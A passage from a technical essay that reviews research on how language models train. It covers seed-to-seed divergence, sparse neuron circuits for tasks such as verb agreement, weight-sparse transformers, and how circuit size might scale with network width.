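Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared the predictions of over 1,400 checkpoints of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. All the models went through the same phases, fitting the statistics of longer and longer word sequences as training continued. A word's frequency, its probability given the few words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98 percent of the variance in word-level predictions. Two models could therefore behave very similarly and still differ in the details.

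Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured those differences in Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each size, they compared the predictions of five training runs on 4,662 tokens (words or pieces of words). In an infinitely wide mean-field network, the predictions do not depend on the random start, so disagreement between runs shows that a network is still far from that limit.

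Between steps 16 and 256, the runs became more alike as they all learned how common each word is. They then diverged until about step 2,000, as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The average loss fell throughout, even while the runs diverged. On rare tokens, the runs were less alike at the end of training than at the beginning. The runs also differed more on nouns and verbs than on words such as "the".

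This gives the rare-input objection some support in practice, since common words hide the disagreement in an average over text. However, the larger Pythia models also have more layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width.

Engineers make use of consistency across model sizes. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) tuned the training settings of small language models separately for 13 types of component, and the tuned settings substantially sped up the training of larger models. This transfer works only if small and large models train similarly in the relevant respects, but settings such as a learning rate apply to whole groups of weights, so choosing them doesn't require finding a particular neuron.

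### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Researchers who look for circuits ask how few neurons a behaviour requires. Many assumed that single neurons respond to too many unrelated things to be useful units, so they trained other networks to extract cleaner features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge this assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta.

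Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to score the neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. They kept the top-scoring neurons active and froze the others at their average activation. If m is the model's average preference for the right verb over the wrong one, the faithfulness of a circuit is

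$$\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{none})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{none})}$$

where "none" means that all the neurons are frozen. A value of 1 means that the circuit fully restores the preference. About 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour, and about 200 brought faithfulness close to 1. Freezing those 200 and leaving the rest active removed nearly all of the preference. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, so 200 is 0.04 percent, and the number of distinct neurons may be lower still because the method counts a neuron separately at each position in the sentence.

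Part of the improvement came from building circuits out of the neurons' activations themselves. Earlier studies had used the layer's output as their neuron baseline, and that output mixes the activations by multiplying them by another weight matrix. Circuits made of the activations were about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. For the same reason, neurons in van Meegen and Sompolinsky's nonlinear networks keep their codes, while those in linear networks drift.

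*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives independent support for using neurons. A transcoder is a wider network trained to imitate a layer with few units active at a time. Many transcoder features are essentially the original neurons, and these change far more during training than the other features, which in one version often stay close to their random starting values.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method selected 257 neurons for this question. They picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons related to Texas and neurons that lead the model to name a capital. They then multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a constant. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the Texas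 group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

The circuits are less compact than they appear from these numbers. Starting from 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections between them to get above 80 percent faithfulness, and they say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The verb test measures only a difference between two verb forms, and the neurons outside the circuit are frozen at their average activity, which may contain whatever all the sentences have in common. Two hundred neurons can therefore account for the choice between singular and plural, but they could not produce the sentence on their own.

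Other tasks need more neurons. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that when the other neurons are frozen at their averages, a language model needs about 1 percent of its neurons, or 4,587, to add correctly 80 percent of the time. The more important a neuron is, the more closely its preactivation follows periodic functions of the numbers being added, much as in the modular addition circuit.

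### Forcing circuits to be small

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary model with the same loss on its training data.

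One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the second signal to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and channels) and nine connections. Another circuit estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that longer lists would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The prediction was correct, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes. Comparing loss curves across widths would not have suggested this test.

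These models are evidence of what training can do under a strict limit on connections, which discourages using more neurons than a task needs. The sixteenfold difference also shows that ordinary networks spread the same tasks over many more connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) similarly finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models have an interpretable role of their own, a far larger share than in an ordinary model. DMFT also implies that single weights in an ordinary network reveal little.

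### Wide agreement and irreplaceable neurons

The experiments on width and those on circuits are compatible because they measure different things. In van Meegen and Sompolinsky's ReLU networks, three outlier neurons identify the classes at any width. Networks with 500 and 5,000 neurons have almost the same kernel and predictions, and three neurons are too few to affect a histogram noticeably. The two networks would therefore match in every comparison that Vyas and colleagues made, but deleting one of the three outliers from either network would stop it from recognizing a class.

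Redrawing a layer is also different from replacing a neuron in place, because the redrawn network works only if the next layer's weights change to match. Suppose one redraws the first layer's jobs at random in the parity network with 800 neurons in the first layer and 400 in the second. If the second layer's weights stay the same, they connect to the wrong neurons, and a preactivation that should be 2 becomes a random number of magnitude about 0.14. The rotations in Guth and colleagues' procedure change the weights to match. Llama's neuron in layer 23 likewise has its effect through connections that formed around it, so a random neuron from the same layer could not take its place.

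A network may depend on a group of neurons even when each neuron in the group is replaceable. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) identified small sets of critical neurons in several language models. Disabling any one of them had little effect, but disabling the whole set made the model collapse suddenly. Either a small peak in the neuron distribution or a group of specialised neurons too small to appear in the limit would behave this way.

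*Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (2025) describes a case from neuroscience in which single neurons' responses drift while the population's summary statistics stay stable. It also notes that focusing on performance means giving up some microscopic detail.

Comparing individual neurons between training runs gives more direct information about the distribution. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) searched five GPT-2 models, trained from different seeds, for neurons that are active on the same inputs. To correct for chance, it subtracted each neuron's correlation with its best match in a randomly rotated layer. Of the 98,304 neurons in one model, only 1,253, or 1.3 percent, exceeded 0.5 after this correction. If a few sharp groups contained most of the neurons, as in the multiplication example, nearly every neuron would have a close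 match in the other runs. The result is compatible with a broad distribution in many dimensions, because two samples from such a distribution rarely contain near-copies.

The small circuits in Llama could come from a distribution with very many small peaks. If its 459,000 neurons were divided equally among 10,000 roles, each role would have about 46 neurons, and random sampling would change that number by about seven from one training run to another. The circuits could also come from neurons whose share of the layer shrinks to zero as the layer gets wider.

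If every layer became ten times as wide, the 200 neurons for verb agreement would become 2,000 if they make up a fixed share of the network, about 630 if they follow Rubin and colleagues' square-root law for specialised neurons, and would stay at 200 if the circuit has a fixed size. Arora and colleagues also tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, but those models differ in depth as well as width. Counting the neurons in one circuit across several widths of the same design, with everything else held constant, would show which of the three possibilities is right.
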